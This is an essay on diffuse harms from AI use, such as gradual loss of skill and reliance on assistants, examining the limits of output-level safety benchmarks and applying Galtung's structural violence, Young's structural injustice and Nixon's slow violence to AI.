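# Diffuse harms from AI that no single output causes, and how to evaluate them

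## Harms that no single output reveals

Diffuse harms from artificial intelligence (AI) arise from many uses or outputs of AI systems together, and nobody can trace them to any single one. Suppose a software engineer asks an AI assistant thirty questions a day, such as why a test fails, what an unfamiliar function does, or how to word an email to a client. The answers are good, often better than a colleague's would have been. After a year she gets more done, but she also asks her colleagues less, checks less of the assistant's work before using it, and takes longer than she once did to find a fault on her own. Even if the year has left her worse off, a reviewer who read all seven thousand or so answers would find nothing wrong with any of them.

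The engineer is fictional, but people in her position exist. *How AI Is Transforming Work at Anthropic* (Anthropic, 2025) reports on a survey of 132 engineers and researchers at the company, which makes the assistant Claude, and on interviews with 53 of them. Questions that employees once asked colleagues now went to Claude first, and one employee estimated that 80 to 90% of their questions did. Some worried about losing practice, and a few noted that supervising Claude's code takes skills that people may lose by letting Claude write it. But about half said they worked with their teammates much as before. Employees estimated that 27% of their Claude-assisted work would not have been done without it. One senior engineer was sad that juniors came by with fewer questions, but said they now got better answers and learned faster. So it is far from obvious that these changes add up to a harm.

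### Output-level evaluation

An output-level evaluation judges an AI system by scoring its responses one at a time. *AILuminate* (Ghosh, Luger and colleagues, 2025) describes a prominent example, which the nonprofit association MLCommons developed with researchers and companies. Testers send a chatbot a prompt meant to draw out something dangerous, illegal or otherwise undesirable in one of 12 hazard categories, from violent crime to unqualified health advice. The chatbot replies once. Specialised language models label whether the reply violates a written standard, and people check a small share of the labels. The combined results determine the chatbot's grade, from Poor to Excellent.

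Developers run similar tests themselves. Anthropic's system card for Claude Fable 5.1, the safety report released with the model in September 2026, gives results for harmful requests across 16 policy areas and seven languages. With no standing instructions, the model responded harmlessly to 94.67% of these requests. In Anthropic's consumer app, which gives the model such instructions, it responded harmlessly to 99.53%.

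This is the right kind of test for dangerous instructions. MLCommons limits its benchmark to hazards "arising directly from the content of the machine response", which a competent grader can find from the response alone. Each bad reply is a failure that a developer can count, reproduce and work on. Anthropic could say, for instance, that the model's score without instructions fell below its predecessor's mainly because of questions about illegal drugs. In one case the model declined to name an injection dose but then explained how to inject more safely. Li, Jiang and Liu (2026), in *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks*, point out that anyone can copy and inspect a dangerous answer, whereas a gradual shift in a user's confidence or reliance may leave no comparable trace.

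If a grader of this kind went through the seven thousand answers the engineer received, it would correctly pass every one, because none was objectionable. The grades would not reflect the practice she lost. Ghosh and colleagues acknowledge this limit, listing "cumulative effects of repeated interactions" among the issues that the benchmark leaves aside. Some developers, including Anthropic, also test whole conversations, in which a simulated user tries to steer the model step by step towards something harmful. These tests still cover far less than a year of ordinary use.

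### Three forms of diffuse harm

A harm is diffuse only if its parts look acceptable one by one, or at least if none of them accounts for the damage, so scale alone does not make a harm diffuse. *Designing escalation criteria for international AI incident response* (2026) discusses an incident in which the chatbot Grok generated about 6,700 non-consensual deepfake images an hour at its peak. Each image might count as moderately severe, and the whole pattern as far worse. But every image is a harmful output on its own, and the person it depicts can point to it, so an output-level evaluation could have caught the harm.

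Repetition can cause this kind of harm to a single person, as with the engineer. Li and colleagues propose investigating a hypothetical scenario in which a user keeps asking an assistant whether a quarrel proves that other people are untrustworthy. Each reply acknowledges the distress and offers a plausible reading. Over many sessions, the assistant keeps endorsing the same account, in terms adapted to what the user will accept, and other readings become harder to consider. *Position* (2026), a paper in favour of language models optimised for their users' well-being, cites reports from real families of weeks of growing reliance, social withdrawal and lost sleep. The families rarely describe a single catastrophic reply. These reports do not establish how much the chatbot contributed, since a person who is becoming unwell may also turn to a chatbot more.

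A second form of harm consists of small effects spread over many people. For example, an assistant might sound slightly more certain than it should, making each of its ten million users slightly quicker to act without a second opinion. No user would notice the change, and a psychologist who examined any one of them would not detect it. It might still cause several thousand bad decisions a year, though nobody could tell which decisions it had caused.

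In the third form, the damage falls on something people share, such as confidence in what they read or an office's habit of asking colleagues for help. An engineer who stops asking mostly hurts herself, but if forty stop, newcomers lose the conversations from which they used to learn who knew what. In *A Taxonomy of Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI*, Uuk, Gutierrez and colleagues (2024) give the example of fake online content that lowers general trust without directly harming any one person. They reviewed 86 academic papers and concluded that AI's risks to society at large rarely have a single source and tend to be cumulative rather than sudden. They set out to record how scholars describe such risks and deliberately did not judge how plausible any of them is, so the 86 papers are good evidence that the worry is widespread but no evidence that trust has fallen.

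### Individual, collective and societal harm

Another way to sort harms is by who suffers them. In *Beyond the individual*, Smuha (2021) follows the philosopher Joel Feinberg in defining harm as a wrongful setback to an interest. Her example is a biased facial recognition system that leads to discrimination against people of colour. Each person who suffers that discrimination has suffered an individual harm. The sum of these harms is a collective harm, even if the victims are strangers with nothing in common but their skin colour. Smuha defines societal harm as a wrongful setback to an interest of society as a whole, over and above the sum of individual losses. In this example, everyone has an interest in living in a society that treats its citizens equally, whatever their own colour and whether or not the system ever scans their face.

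Each of Smuha's kinds of harm can be traceable or diffuse, because "diffuse" describes how a harm comes about, not who bears it. Some hypothetical cases show this.

| Kind of harm | Traceable to particular outputs | Diffuse |
|---|---|---|
| Individual | A false match leads police to detain the wrong man | An engineer loses the ability to check code after a year of good answers |
| Collective | A system produces hundreds of false matches, each of which its victim could in principle look up | Millions of users become slightly quicker to act without a second opinion |
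| Societal | One forged recording decides a close election | People come to doubt genuine recordings as convincing fakes multiply |

The bottom left cell is probably the rarest. Smuha observes that societal harm, like pollution, typically comes from widespread or repeated practices and often shows only later. Thomas and Bartolo (2022), in *AI Harms are Societal, Not Just Individual*, illustrate the comparison with a chemical plant that releases waste into the air once a week. A single release may do very little harm. People nearby may not know they are breathing the waste, and a neighbour who develops asthma will struggle to link it to the plant, because genes and other exposures also cause asthma.

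### Baseline, effect size and spillover

The neighbour has trouble finding the right comparison, a problem that affects every claim about a diffuse harm. The baseline is what would have happened without the AI use, which people easily confuse with what happened before it. Over the same year the engineer may have changed teams, started working from home or grown tired of her job, any of which could explain why she talks to colleagues less. Nobody can observe how that year would have gone without the assistant, so researchers approximate it with a comparison group, ideally by deciding at random who gets the assistant. Anthropic's survey had no such group. Employees recalled how they had worked twelve months earlier, and they answered without anonymity to the company that employs them and makes Claude. Their reports are a useful record of what they noticed, but cannot show how much of the change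 Claude caused.

Even large numbers can leave it unclear how much harm a system has caused. Thomas and Bartolo report that the number of Americans receiving unemployment benefits fell by 40% in the three weeks after the government brought in ID.me, a service that verifies identity by facial recognition. Some of those who lost benefits were presumably fraudsters, but it is unclear how many were in genuine need, so the drop could reflect a serious harm, a success, or a good deal of both. *Designing escalation criteria for international AI incident response* counts the roughly 500,000 weekly ChatGPT users who show risk factors for psychosis, mania or suicidal thinking as a population-level effect. A user base as large as ChatGPT's would include many people in such distress even if chatbots had never existed, so the figure shows how many people a careless system could hurt rather than how many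 it has hurt.

An effect size measures a difference relative to the ordinary spread among people. It is the users' average minus the comparison group's average, divided by the standard deviation, which measures how widely individual scores scatter around their average. If engineers without an assistant average 70 points on a fault-finding test, with a standard deviation of 10, and regular users average 68, the effect size is (68 − 70) / 10 = −0.2. Nobody could pick out the users by their scores, since the average user still scores higher than about 42% of the non-users.

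The same shift matters more at the bottom of the scale. If scores in both groups follow a bell curve with the same spread, and an engineer needs 50 points to work safely, then about 2.3% of non-users fall short, compared with 3.6% of users. In a population of a million users, that is about 13,000 more people below the line, none of whom could prove that they would otherwise have been above it. This calculation assumes that everyone shifts by the same small amount. An average of −0.2 could also come from a few people losing a great deal while most lose nothing, and Li and colleagues warn that averages can hide a harmed subgroup in this way.

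A spillover is an effect of one person's AI use on people who did not use it. The senior engineer who misses the juniors' questions is affected by one. SmarterArticles' *AI at Work* (2026), a blog post, reports figures from a survey of just over 1,000 American desk workers by BetterUp Labs and the Stanford Social Media Lab. Twenty per cent said that they habitually go to AI rather than to colleagues, and 49% said that teammates come to them less often because the teammates go to AI first. Respondents are well placed to notice that they get fewer questions, but they are partly guessing at the reason.

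Spillovers can be welcome, as when a colleague gets an uninterrupted afternoon, but they also bias comparisons between users and non-users. Suppose half an office uses an assistant and researchers compare the two halves. The non-users are affected too, because they get fewer questions and fewer people are in the habit of answering theirs. If both halves lose in the same way, the difference between them understates the assistant's effect on the office, and could be zero even though everyone is worse off.

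### The two questions

Gradual change is not always harmful. People give up old skills all the time, and usually nobody minds. One of Anthropic's engineers said of the skills that were fading, "I just don't need them anymore". If that is true, it is hard to see what the engineer has lost, but if supervising the AI assistant requires those skills, the loss is real. Li and colleagues hold that an assessment must specify an adverse outcome before it can identify a harm, because advice is supposed to change people and a user may end up more capable or less lonely. Smuha's definition adds the word "wrongful", which is hard to apply when everyone involved has behaved reasonably. Two older concepts were meant for such cases. Structural violence, the peace researcher Johan Galtung's term, is avoidable harm built into social arrangements, with no identifiable person who inflicts it. Slow violence,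 the literary scholar Rob Nixon's term, is harm so gradual, delayed and dispersed that people rarely recognise it as violence.

The other question is how anyone could detect such a harm and take responsibility for it. Detection requires evidence about a trajectory, meaning the sequence of a person's or institution's uses of AI over time and the changes that accompany it. Responsibility requires someone with a reason to care. *Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026) matched 1,901 AI incidents with the risk warnings that the companies involved had filed with the US securities regulator. The filings covered the relevant type of risk for 67% of system failures, such as errors and security flaws, but for only 2% of harms to social systems, such as disinformation and damage to the information that a public relies on. Allmendinger and colleagues suggest that companies have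 little financial reason to mention harms to social systems, because these harms fall on everyone and so rarely give any one person a claim. This is an inference, since they examined the filings but not the costs, though Smuha finds a similar gap in legal remedies that depend on an individual plaintiff. The engineer would face the same problem, since she has seven thousand answers and no complaint about any of them.

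## Structural violence: harm without an identifiable perpetrator

Losses with nobody to blame, like the engineer's, are older than AI. Galtung (1969), in *Violence, Peace, and Peace Research*, started from the ordinary idea of violence as one person deliberately injuring or killing another. By that standard, a country with no killings but widespread avoidable starvation is at peace. Galtung wanted peace to be both the absence of violence and worth having, so he broadened the definition of violence.

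By Galtung's definition, violence is present when people are "being influenced so that their actual somatic and mental realizations" fall below "their potential realizations". "Somatic" means bodily, and a realization is something a person manages to be or do, such as living to old age or learning to read. He calls violence "the cause of the difference between the potential and the actual", and he includes anything that keeps the difference from shrinking. The potential is whatever the knowledge and resources of the time make possible, so a difference indicates violence only if people could have avoided it.

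Galtung illustrates this with tuberculosis. A death from it in the eighteenth century was probably not violence, because nobody knew how to prevent it, but a death from it today is, because the medicine to treat it exists. Likewise, a life expectancy of thirty was not a sign of violence in the Neolithic period but would be one now. In 1969 Galtung did not count earthquake deaths as violence, because nobody could prevent them, but he added in a note that the case changes if some people live in solid concrete houses and others in shacks that collapse at the first tremor.

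Violence in this sense can therefore increase without anyone's life getting worse. Galtung points out that a scientist who makes something newly possible widens the gap between potential and actual for everyone who goes without it. Suppose an AI tutor could teach children to read a year earlier, but only half of a country's schools get it. Children in the other schools learn as they did before. If their schools could have had the tutor, the lost year now counts as violence, though Galtung allows for some delay while new knowledge spreads.

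### Actors, intentions and rewards

Galtung describes six dimensions of violence and considers the most important to be whether somebody commits it. When one husband beats his wife, the violence is personal. When "one million husbands keep one million wives in ignorance", it is structural, because the wives' ignorance would outlast a change of husbands. The numbers alone don't make it structural, since a million beatings would be a million acts of personal violence. The example is a little awkward because keeping someone in ignorance sounds like something a husband does. Galtung's clearer example is a society in which the upper classes live twice as long as the lower classes although nobody attacks anybody.

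Whether anyone intends the harm is a separate dimension. Guilt in Judaeo-Christian ethics and Roman law depends largely on intention, while Galtung defines violence only by its consequences. He warns that an ethics directed against intended violence may end up "catching the small fry and letting the big fish loose". He thinks attending only to structures would be just as mistaken.

AI safety research has a similar blind spot, which some researchers acknowledge. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) uses the more neutral term "structural risks" for harms that no human or AI intends and that develop slowly enough that people could, in principle, counteract them. Its examples include AI companions that distract people from real relationships, and a weaker sense of achievement as AI does more of people's work. The report leaves such risks out of its scope,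 on the grounds that they probably have no single technical solution and may need a broader political discussion. Leaving them out is sensible if someone else works on them.

Three more of Galtung's dimensions matter for AI. Violence can be psychological as well as physical, and his examples include lies and indoctrination that reduce what a mind can do. Violence can also work through reward. He writes that a consumer society rewards people well for consuming and does not punish those who abstain, yet it may still narrow what they do with their lives. A pleasant and useful assistant could have the same effect, so we can't tell whether it harms people just from whether they enjoy using it. Violence can also be latent, when nothing has happened yet but people's situation could easily deteriorate. For example, an office that has stopped training anyone to find faults without AI may run well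 until the AI makes a mistake.

Galtung also explains why such harms attract few complaints. People harmed by a structure "may be persuaded not to perceive this at all", whereas the victim of a beating usually notices it. This is plausible, but it makes the theory harder to test, because there would also be few complaints if there were no harm.

### The assistant as default adviser

Suppose most people in a country take their questions about money, work and family quarrels to one AI assistant before they ask anyone else, and the advice is usually good. This is structural violence if a structure causes an avoidable gap between what people could achieve and what they do achieve.

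In a hypothetical test of how well people spot bad advice, people who have never used the assistant average 70 points, and regular users average 72. If the company could offer a version that asks users for their own view before answering, its users would average 76. The ordinary assistant has therefore raised its users' scores by two points but left them four points below what they could have reached. Only that shortfall matters to Galtung, so he can call it violence even though the product has left its users better off, which a developer might find absurd. A tuberculosis patient today is also better off than one in 1750, but that does not excuse a death that a cheap drug would have prevented.

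Potential is harder to establish in real cases than in invented ones. For lifespan, Galtung suggests using the average among people who already benefit fully from existing knowledge and resources, rather than the age of the oldest person alive, who may just have lucky genes. For advice from an AI assistant, researchers could similarly look at users who also have good teachers, well-informed friends and time to think. They would still have to decide which abilities to test, and Galtung concedes that the meaning of "potential" becomes "highly problematic" when it concerns the mind. His rough guide, which he calls unsatisfactory, is whether there is consensus that something is valuable. Avoidable illiteracy counts as violence because almost everyone values literacy, but a shortage of Christians does not, because the value of being Christian is controversial.

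Independent judgement is less widely valued than literacy but more widely valued than Christianity. Most people would say they want it, but they disagree about how much a person should work out alone when a good adviser is available. Someone who has forgotten how to fill in a tax return may not miss the skill. The claim that people have fallen below their potential is therefore strongest where they still need the lost ability, as an engineer does if she has to supervise the assistant's code.

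The gap must also be avoidable, which a better design on paper does not establish. If users found the extra question annoying and moved to a worse assistant, the 76 points might be out of reach. People also have limited time to practise, so nobody can reach their full potential in every skill at once, and Galtung gives no rule for trading one ability against another. The philosopher Mark Vorobej tries to simplify the definition by saying that violence occurs when someone is "worse off overall than she otherwise could have been". The word "overall" at least allows for trade-offs. But Raimondi, in *The Concept of Violence*, a review of Vorobej's book of that name, objects that this version leaves out influence, and with it the social practices and institutions that make the violence structural. The definition would therefore count someone who freely chose the wrong career as a victim of violence.

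Reliance on an AI assistant looks structural if a user who wants to go back to asking people finds that she can't, because her employer sets deadlines that assume she has the assistant, her colleagues no longer make time for questions, and the local advice centre has closed for lack of visitors. Each of these changes may have been reasonable, but together they mean that she would not get back what she had before just by giving up the assistant. The product's popularity alone is not enough to make the case structural, because people can form a habit and drop it again.

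Galtung thinks the general formula behind structural violence is inequality, above all in power. One mechanism that sustains inequality is a network in which people of low rank deal with one another only through someone of high rank. Advice that used to pass between neighbours and now comes from one company's model fits that pattern. But the pattern does not show that the company uses its position against anyone, and an assistant that gives a cleaner the same good financial advice as a director may well reduce inequality. The default adviser could therefore meet Galtung's definition of structural violence, which requires only an avoidable gap with a social cause, and still be a rather poor fit for his account of how such violence works.

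### Is it still violence?

An obvious objection is that hardly anyone would call the four-point shortfall violence. In the *Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy* entry *Violence*, Coady (1998) argues that Galtung's concept includes every form of social injustice, whereas people ordinarily use the word for things like beatings and torture. An unfair tax may lead to violence, or need violence to enforce it, without being violence. Coady also thinks the broad concept is bad for reform because it encourages the belief that all social evils are one problem with one solution. Better gun control might reduce violence in the United States and do nothing about poverty. He also says that the concept's supporters treat violence as wrong from the start, and so avoid the question of whether it is sometimes justified.

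Coady's own definition requires force that causes injury or damage. He includes psychological force, but only when the pressure is immediate and specific, as when a parent humiliates a vulnerable child to the point of collapse. A year of helpful answers from an AI falls far outside this definition.

In *Structural Violence*, Vorobej replies that a careful reading of Galtung undercuts each of Coady's criticisms. Galtung's article supports Vorobej on two of them. Galtung does not believe that personal and structural violence have a single cure. He keeps the two apart, denies that ending one reliably ends the other, and likens choosing between them to choosing between research on cancer and on heart disease. He also does not assume that violence is never justified. He judges, while admitting that this is only an impression, that the personal violence of the Cuban revolution did less harm than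 the structural violence it removed. The complaint about ordinary language is harder to answer, and Galtung partly accepts it, since he sometimes writes "social injustice" instead of "structural violence" "in order not to overwork the word violence".

Another reply is that narrow definitions of violence miss too much. The chapter *What is Violence?* discusses the philosopher John Harris's argument about rebels who poison the drinking water or lock people in their houses until they starve. These rebels use no force on their victims' bodies, yet anyone worried about violence should worry about them. The examples show that violence doesn't require force, but they give little support to Galtung's view, because in each one somebody decides to kill. Harris's own definition requires an agent who knew, or ought to have known, that the harm would follow. A developer might meet that condition if it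 had good evidence that its product was damaging its users, but it might not without such evidence, and the users' colleagues would not either.

The dispute matters less for AI than it appears. According to the same chapter, Coady denies that murder by slow poisoning over several years is violence, but he presumably still thinks the poisoner should be imprisoned. Likewise, whether the default adviser harms people doesn't depend on whether the harm is called violence.

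### Structural injustice

The philosopher Iris Marion Young wrote about structural injustice rather than structural violence. Her example is Sandy, a single mother of two who works in a shopping mall and is about to become homeless through no fault of her own or anyone else's. Sandy's landlord is selling the building, and many other people, most of them acting lawfully and in their own interest, have helped make housing scarce and expensive. Young calls the result an injustice because it unfairly limits some people's options and threatens them with deprivation, while others benefit. She also built a theory of responsibility on this idea.

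A harm must be unfair to count as structural injustice, but nobody has to work out a person's full potential to identify it. The unfairness requirement changes the verdict on some AI cases. An experienced engineer who has lost some practice but kept a good job is not an obvious victim of injustice. A newcomer who can find nobody to learn from, at a firm that profits from the time its senior staff have saved, has a stronger claim to being treated unjustly.

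McKeown (2024) thinks Young is too quick to treat such outcomes as nobody's doing (*Pure, Avoidable, and Deliberate Structural Injustice*). Landlords could charge less and evict fewer people, and governments could change the law. McKeown cites a programme that gave legal aid to families in the South Bronx between 2005 and 2008 and prevented eviction in 86% of cases. She therefore distinguishes three types of structural injustice, which the table applies to hypothetical versions of the default adviser.

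| Type | Position of the powerful | McKeown's example | The default adviser |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pure | Too constrained to change an outcome that nobody intends | Housing as Young describes it | Competition would ruin any developer that made its assistant less convenient |
| Avoidable | Able to change a foreseeable outcome, but fail to | Housing as McKeown sees it | A developer knows of a cheap design that preserves users' skills and does not adopt it |
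| Deliberate | Maintain the injustice because they gain from it | Clothing companies that lobby to keep sweatshop wages low | A developer finds that dependence raises revenue and designs for it |

The same assistant, with the same effects on its users, could belong in any of the three rows. Deciding between them takes evidence about what the developer knew and could afford, which studies of users won't provide. Bufacchi (2024), in *Where is the injustice in structural injustice?*, also objects that McKeown leaves "injustice" undefined and does not sufficiently analyse intention, on which her deliberate type depends. The word "unfair" therefore poses a problem for her account similar to the one "potential" poses for Galtung's.

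*The Benchmark Trap* (Branford and Kraft, 2026) applies the work of Young and McKeown to AI benchmarks, the standard tests developers use to compare and rank their systems. High scores bring citations, prestige and investment, so it is rational for researchers to work on whatever the popular benchmarks measure. Work on less widely spoken languages, for instance, gets little credit because most popular benchmarks test only English. Well-funded institutions create most of the popular benchmarks and can best afford to compete on them. No single researcher's choice is objectionable, but Branford and Kraft argue that together these choices marginalize poorer laboratories and whole lines of research.

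Branford and Kraft find four of Young's five "faces of oppression" in this system: exploitation, marginalisation, powerlessness and cultural imperialism. They do not make the same claim about the fifth, violence, although they say in a footnote that benchmarks indirectly help to legitimise systems that promote it. They count ordinary users among the powerless because users have to trust scores as evidence of which system is best. Branford and Kraft classify the injustice as avoidable, since nobody designed the system to cause harm but the leading laboratories could change it.

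The mechanism is believable, and it is a good example of acts that are acceptable individually but questionable in combination. The evidence for the harm is weaker. Branford and Kraft cite a review of 445 benchmarks for language models, more than half of which rested on a contested definition of what they measured or on none at all. The review shows that many benchmarks are poor, but the argument also depends on what researchers would have produced under a different system, which the review doesn't show. Some of their cases are not structural, because they involve acts by particular people. For example, Meta's former chief AI scientist said that the results of its Llama 4 models "were fudged a little bit".

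### Algorithmic violence

Other writers have kept the word "violence" and applied it to AI. *On Algorithmic Violence* (Onuoha, 2017) proposed the term for the violence that an algorithm or automated decision system inflicts "by preventing people from meeting their basic needs". This is much narrower than Galtung's concept. It would cover a system that wrongly cuts off someone's benefits, but not an assistant that leaves its users four points short on a test.

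*Algorithmic assemblages of power* (Ricaurte Quijano, 2025) opens with the case of Walter Ferguson, a Costa Rican calypso singer who sang about losing his pension after computer output led officials to believe he had money and property. He understood what had happened but could not get it reversed. Ricaurte Quijano attributes the injustice to structural violence, a term that draws attention to the imbalance of power between Ferguson and the officials, which a report of a "data error" would leave out. But the harm came from one decision about one man, so it was not diffuse, and an appeals office with the power to correct that decision would have been a remedy.

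Ricaurte Quijano argues more broadly that research on AI harm concentrates too much on biased data and models, and should also cover labour conditions, the extraction of natural resources and the balance of power between countries. This is a fair point about scope, but to make it she defines violence as the capacity to produce harm as a result of unequal power. Almost every institution has more power than the individuals it deals with, so almost any harm it could do them would count as violence, and Coady's objection applies fully.

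The word "violence" can also discourage people from looking for evidence of benefits. McQuillan (2023), in *Predicted benefits, proven harms*, describes algorithmic violence as a single thread running through all contemporary AI. He wants writers to drop "the compulsion to show balance", because he considers the harms demonstrated and the social benefits speculative. Even if that were a fair summary of the evidence in 2023, dropping balance would be a poor rule for research, because judging whether an assistant has left people worse off requires counting how it has helped them. Galtung's definition of violence also depends on benefits, since a death from tuberculosis counts as violence today only because medicine can prevent it.

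## Slow violence: harm too gradual to register as an event

Galtung's definition compares what people achieve with what they could achieve, and a researcher could make that comparison on a single day. The engineer's loss took a year, and she did not become noticeably worse at her job on any one day. *Slow Violence and the Environmentalism of the Poor* (Nixon, 2011) describes harms that build up like this, mostly environmental ones. Nixon defines slow violence as violence that happens "gradually and out of sight", does delayed damage that is spread over time and space, and is not usually seen as violence.

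One of Nixon's cases is Agent Orange, a herbicide that American forces sprayed over Vietnam during the war. It contained dioxin, a poison that builds up in the fat of ducks and fish and then in the people who eat them. The harm is gradual because each meal adds only a little. It is delayed because people fall ill years after exposure, and Nixon counts among the victims thousands of children born decades after the war. It is dispersed over a large area and several generations. It is out of sight because people can't see the dioxin in their food.

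Whether people see such harm as violence depends partly on how they count casualties. Nixon quotes a 2003 *New York Times* editorial on the Vietnam War, which estimated that the United States had killed or helped to kill at least 1.5 million people "during our dozen years there". He objects that this phrase limits the count to deaths during the war. By his account, hundreds of thousands of people survived the war and later died because of Agent Orange. A villager who died in 1990 of cancer caused by Agent Orange would be seen as a cancer patient and left out of the editorial's total.

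Slow violence can still leave good evidence. In 2002 the environmental scientist Arnold Schecter reported dioxin in the blood of residents of Bien Hoa at 135 times the level in Hanoi, far north of the spraying. By the time Nixon wrote, a committee of the US Institute of Medicine had linked seventeen medical conditions to Agent Orange. Neither finding gives a death toll, so Nixon's figure of hundreds of thousands of deaths is less certain than the blood measurements.

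### What Nixon adds to Galtung

Nixon shares Galtung's interest in injustice, hidden agency and violence that people do not perceive. But in *Slow Violence and the Environmentalism of the Poor*, he objects that Galtung made structural violence sound motionless by calling it "essentially static". Nixon wants to draw attention to change, and to how time separates an effect from its cause.

Suppose engineers in two offices average 68 points on a fault-finding test and could average 76 with better training. One office has always averaged 68, while the other has slipped from 76 over ten years. Both have the same avoidable gap, so both meet Galtung's definition, but only the office that slipped could be a case of slow violence. Galtung knew that the gap could widen as knowledge grows, but his definition doesn't require anyone to ask how a gap arose.

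Slow violence can also have an obvious perpetrator. Nixon mentions domestic abuse in which someone withholds food, medical treatment or company for a long time. That harm is slow but not diffuse, because one person inflicts it. A harm can also be diffuse but fast, for example if thousands of investors act on similar AI advice one morning and a share price collapses. The engineer's loss, if it is a loss, is both slow and diffuse.

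Nixon also describes what he calls the problem of representation. Explosions and collapsing towers make good television, but slow disasters "star nobody", so writers have to find images and stories that make people care about them. Politicians treat slow harms as critical but never urgent, because the benefits of preventing them arrive long after the next election. In an interview with Social Text (2011), Nixon calls the result "temporal outsourcing", meaning that people pass harm on to those who live later, much as companies move pollution to poorer countries. A firm could do this with AI if it stopped training juniors, which saved its senior staff a lot of time, and found ten years later that it had nobody to promote. The managers who made that decision might have left by then.

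### Teo on AI and human rights

Some applications of the concept to AI stay close to Nixon's subject. *Environmental Slow AI* (2026) applies it to the resources AI systems consume and the waste they produce. A user who types a prompt sees only a chat window, while the consequences fall on other places and later generations. The paper therefore favours showing users how much each answer consumes and wastes. These quantities are physical, so an engineer could at least estimate them.

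In *Artificial intelligence and its 'slow violence' to human rights* (2025), Sue Anne Teo, a human rights researcher at Lund University, extends the concept well beyond pollution. She argues that AI is gradually wearing away the foundations of the human rights framework as well as threatening particular rights, and she describes the damage at three levels.

Human rights are supposed to help individuals hold the powerful to account, but Teo argues that people harmed by AI systems are increasingly unable to understand what happened or to find anyone who must answer for it. Her blog post *Human Rights and Artificial Intelligence* describes how, from 2013 to 2019, the Dutch authorities relied on an AI system that falsely flagged thousands of families for childcare benefits fraud. The system treated ethnic minorities and people with two nationalities as high-risk, and many of the accused families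 lost jobs and homes. The case is strong evidence of harm but a poor example of diffuse harm, because every family received a false accusation and a demand for money, which they almost certainly noticed. It was harder for any one family to see that the same thing was happening to thousands of others, and why.

The next level consists of the reasons behind particular rights, such as privacy, freedom of expression and freedom of thought. Teo argues that AI undermines the assumptions people originally used to justify these rights. Her slides for a talk, *Human Dignity and Artificial Intelligence* (2022), suggest how this might work for freedom of thought. The law mostly deals with how people express their thoughts, while an adaptive system can affect the choices they see before they have formed any thoughts to express. A government that jails someone for her opinions clearly violates her rights,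 but an assistant that always presents the same three pension options forces nobody to do anything, even if most of its users end up thinking about pensions in the same way.

The last level is human dignity, on which the other rights rest. Teo distinguishes four readings of dignity: that nobody should treat a person as a mere instrument, that vulnerable groups need protection, that people have a worth of their own and should be able to act on it, and that humanity as a whole deserves protection. In her 2022 slides, she thought these readings "go a long way" towards covering AI, though they needed additions. In her 2025 article, however, she argues that even broad readings of dignity cannot deal with the new challenges.

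Much of this argument is about harm to a body of legal thought, so the word "violence" fits even less well than it did for the default adviser. A legal justification can go out of date without leaving anyone worse off, if lawyers find a better one. The claim about individuals is the easiest to check, because researchers could count how many people automated decisions have wronged and how many of those people obtained a remedy.

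Teo's earlier article from 2022, titled *How Artificial Intelligence Systems Challenge the Conceptual Foundations of the Human Rights Legal Framework*, argues more narrowly that AI harms fit human rights law badly in their salience, timing and causation. This argument does not depend on calling the harm violence. On salience, the article quotes the disability rights activist Mia Ahlgren, who asks how a rejected job applicant would know that an algorithm had rejected her because of her disability. One of the cases it cites illustrates the problem of timing. Biometric databases in Afghanistan fell to the Taliban, and the records became dangerous years after officials had collected them. Causation is hard to establish when many systems interact. The article cites reports that algorithms probably caused the sudden fall of the pound in October 2016, but also a later finding by the Bank for International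 Settlements that no single factor did.

Teo (2025), in *The Unbearable Likeness of Being*, adds that human rights responses focus on observable harms and neglect the conditions that make harm possible. This is a persuasive description of a gap in the law. The gap means that a harm could go without a remedy, but someone still has to show that the harm occurred.

### Dioxin and judgement

Schecter could compare blood samples from two cities. The table lists what researchers might use instead if the suspected harm were weaker judgement or lower trust.

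| | Dioxin | Weaker judgement | Lower trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exposure | Living where aircraft sprayed | Number of questions asked and answers accepted unchecked | Number of convincing fakes encountered |
| Trace in the person | Dioxin in the blood | None | None |
| Outcome | Disease | Score on a task done without the assistant | Rejection of genuine recordings |
| Comparison | Residents of Hanoi | Similar people without the assistant | Similar people who have met fewer fakes |

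The biggest weakness of the analogy is that an assistant's answers leave no physical trace in the person who uses them. Dioxin stays in the body, so scientists can still find it thirty years later. If nobody tested an engineer before she started using the assistant, her earlier ability can no longer be measured. A low test score is also harder to interpret than dioxin at 135 times the level in Hanoi, because it has many more possible causes.

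In other ways AI is easier to study than pollution. An assistant's records can show exactly how often the engineer used it and what it told her, while a villager in Bien Hoa has no list of contaminated meals. The harm may also be easier to reverse than most cancers, because a person might regain a lost skill with a few months of practice. A skill that a whole office had lost would be harder to restore, since nobody would be left to teach it.

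The victims differ too. Nixon says that people without resources are the main casualties of slow violence, and the villagers did not choose to eat dioxin. The engineer chose her assistant, likes it and gets more done. Her choice matters, but she agreed to each answer separately and may never have considered what seven thousand of them would do, and her employer may have left her little choice anyway. The newcomer whose questions go unanswered had no part in the engineer's decision to use the assistant.

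Some people also benefit from pollution. Oil and gas companies employ about 16% of Louisiana's workers, by an industry estimate, though the people who earn those wages are often not the ones who breathe the fumes. A person who uses an AI assistant often gets both the benefit and the loss, and can reasonably decide the trade is worth it. Nixon's concept therefore fits best where the harms of AI fall on people who neither chose it nor gained from it.

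### "Out of sight to whom?"

The geographer Thom Davies thinks Nixon exaggerates how invisible slow violence is. *Slow violence and toxic geographies* (Davies, 2019) describes research between 2016 and 2018 in Freetown, a small, mostly Black settlement in Louisiana. It lies on an 85-mile stretch of the Mississippi with 136 petrochemical plants and seven oil refineries. A resident whom Davies calls Daisy had lived there for seventy years and said the grass no longer grew as green as before. Others described dying trees, missing frogs and birds, and cracks in their door frames. Davies often could not see these changes, but the residents could, because they remembered what the place had been like.

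Davies concludes that slow violence continues because the stories of those affected "do not count", not because there are too few of them. Nixon partly anticipates this when he asks who has the authority to be a witness and notes that poor communities that raise concerns often face well-funded attempts to manufacture doubt. But Davies is right that "out of sight" usually means out of sight of journalists, officials and scholars.

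Residents' reports are better evidence of a change than of its cause. One resident told Davies that everyone there knows someone with cancer, but that is probably true of most places. The reports are most useful for deciding where to investigate.

People affected by AI may likewise be the first to notice gradual harm. The senior engineer at Anthropic noticed that juniors had stopped coming by, which no review of Claude's answers would have revealed. Families have noticed a relative withdrawing. People have more trouble noticing a decline in their own judgement, because noticing it takes good judgement. A colleague or spouse may be more likely to see it, but a shift of 0.2 standard deviations may be too small for anyone to notice.

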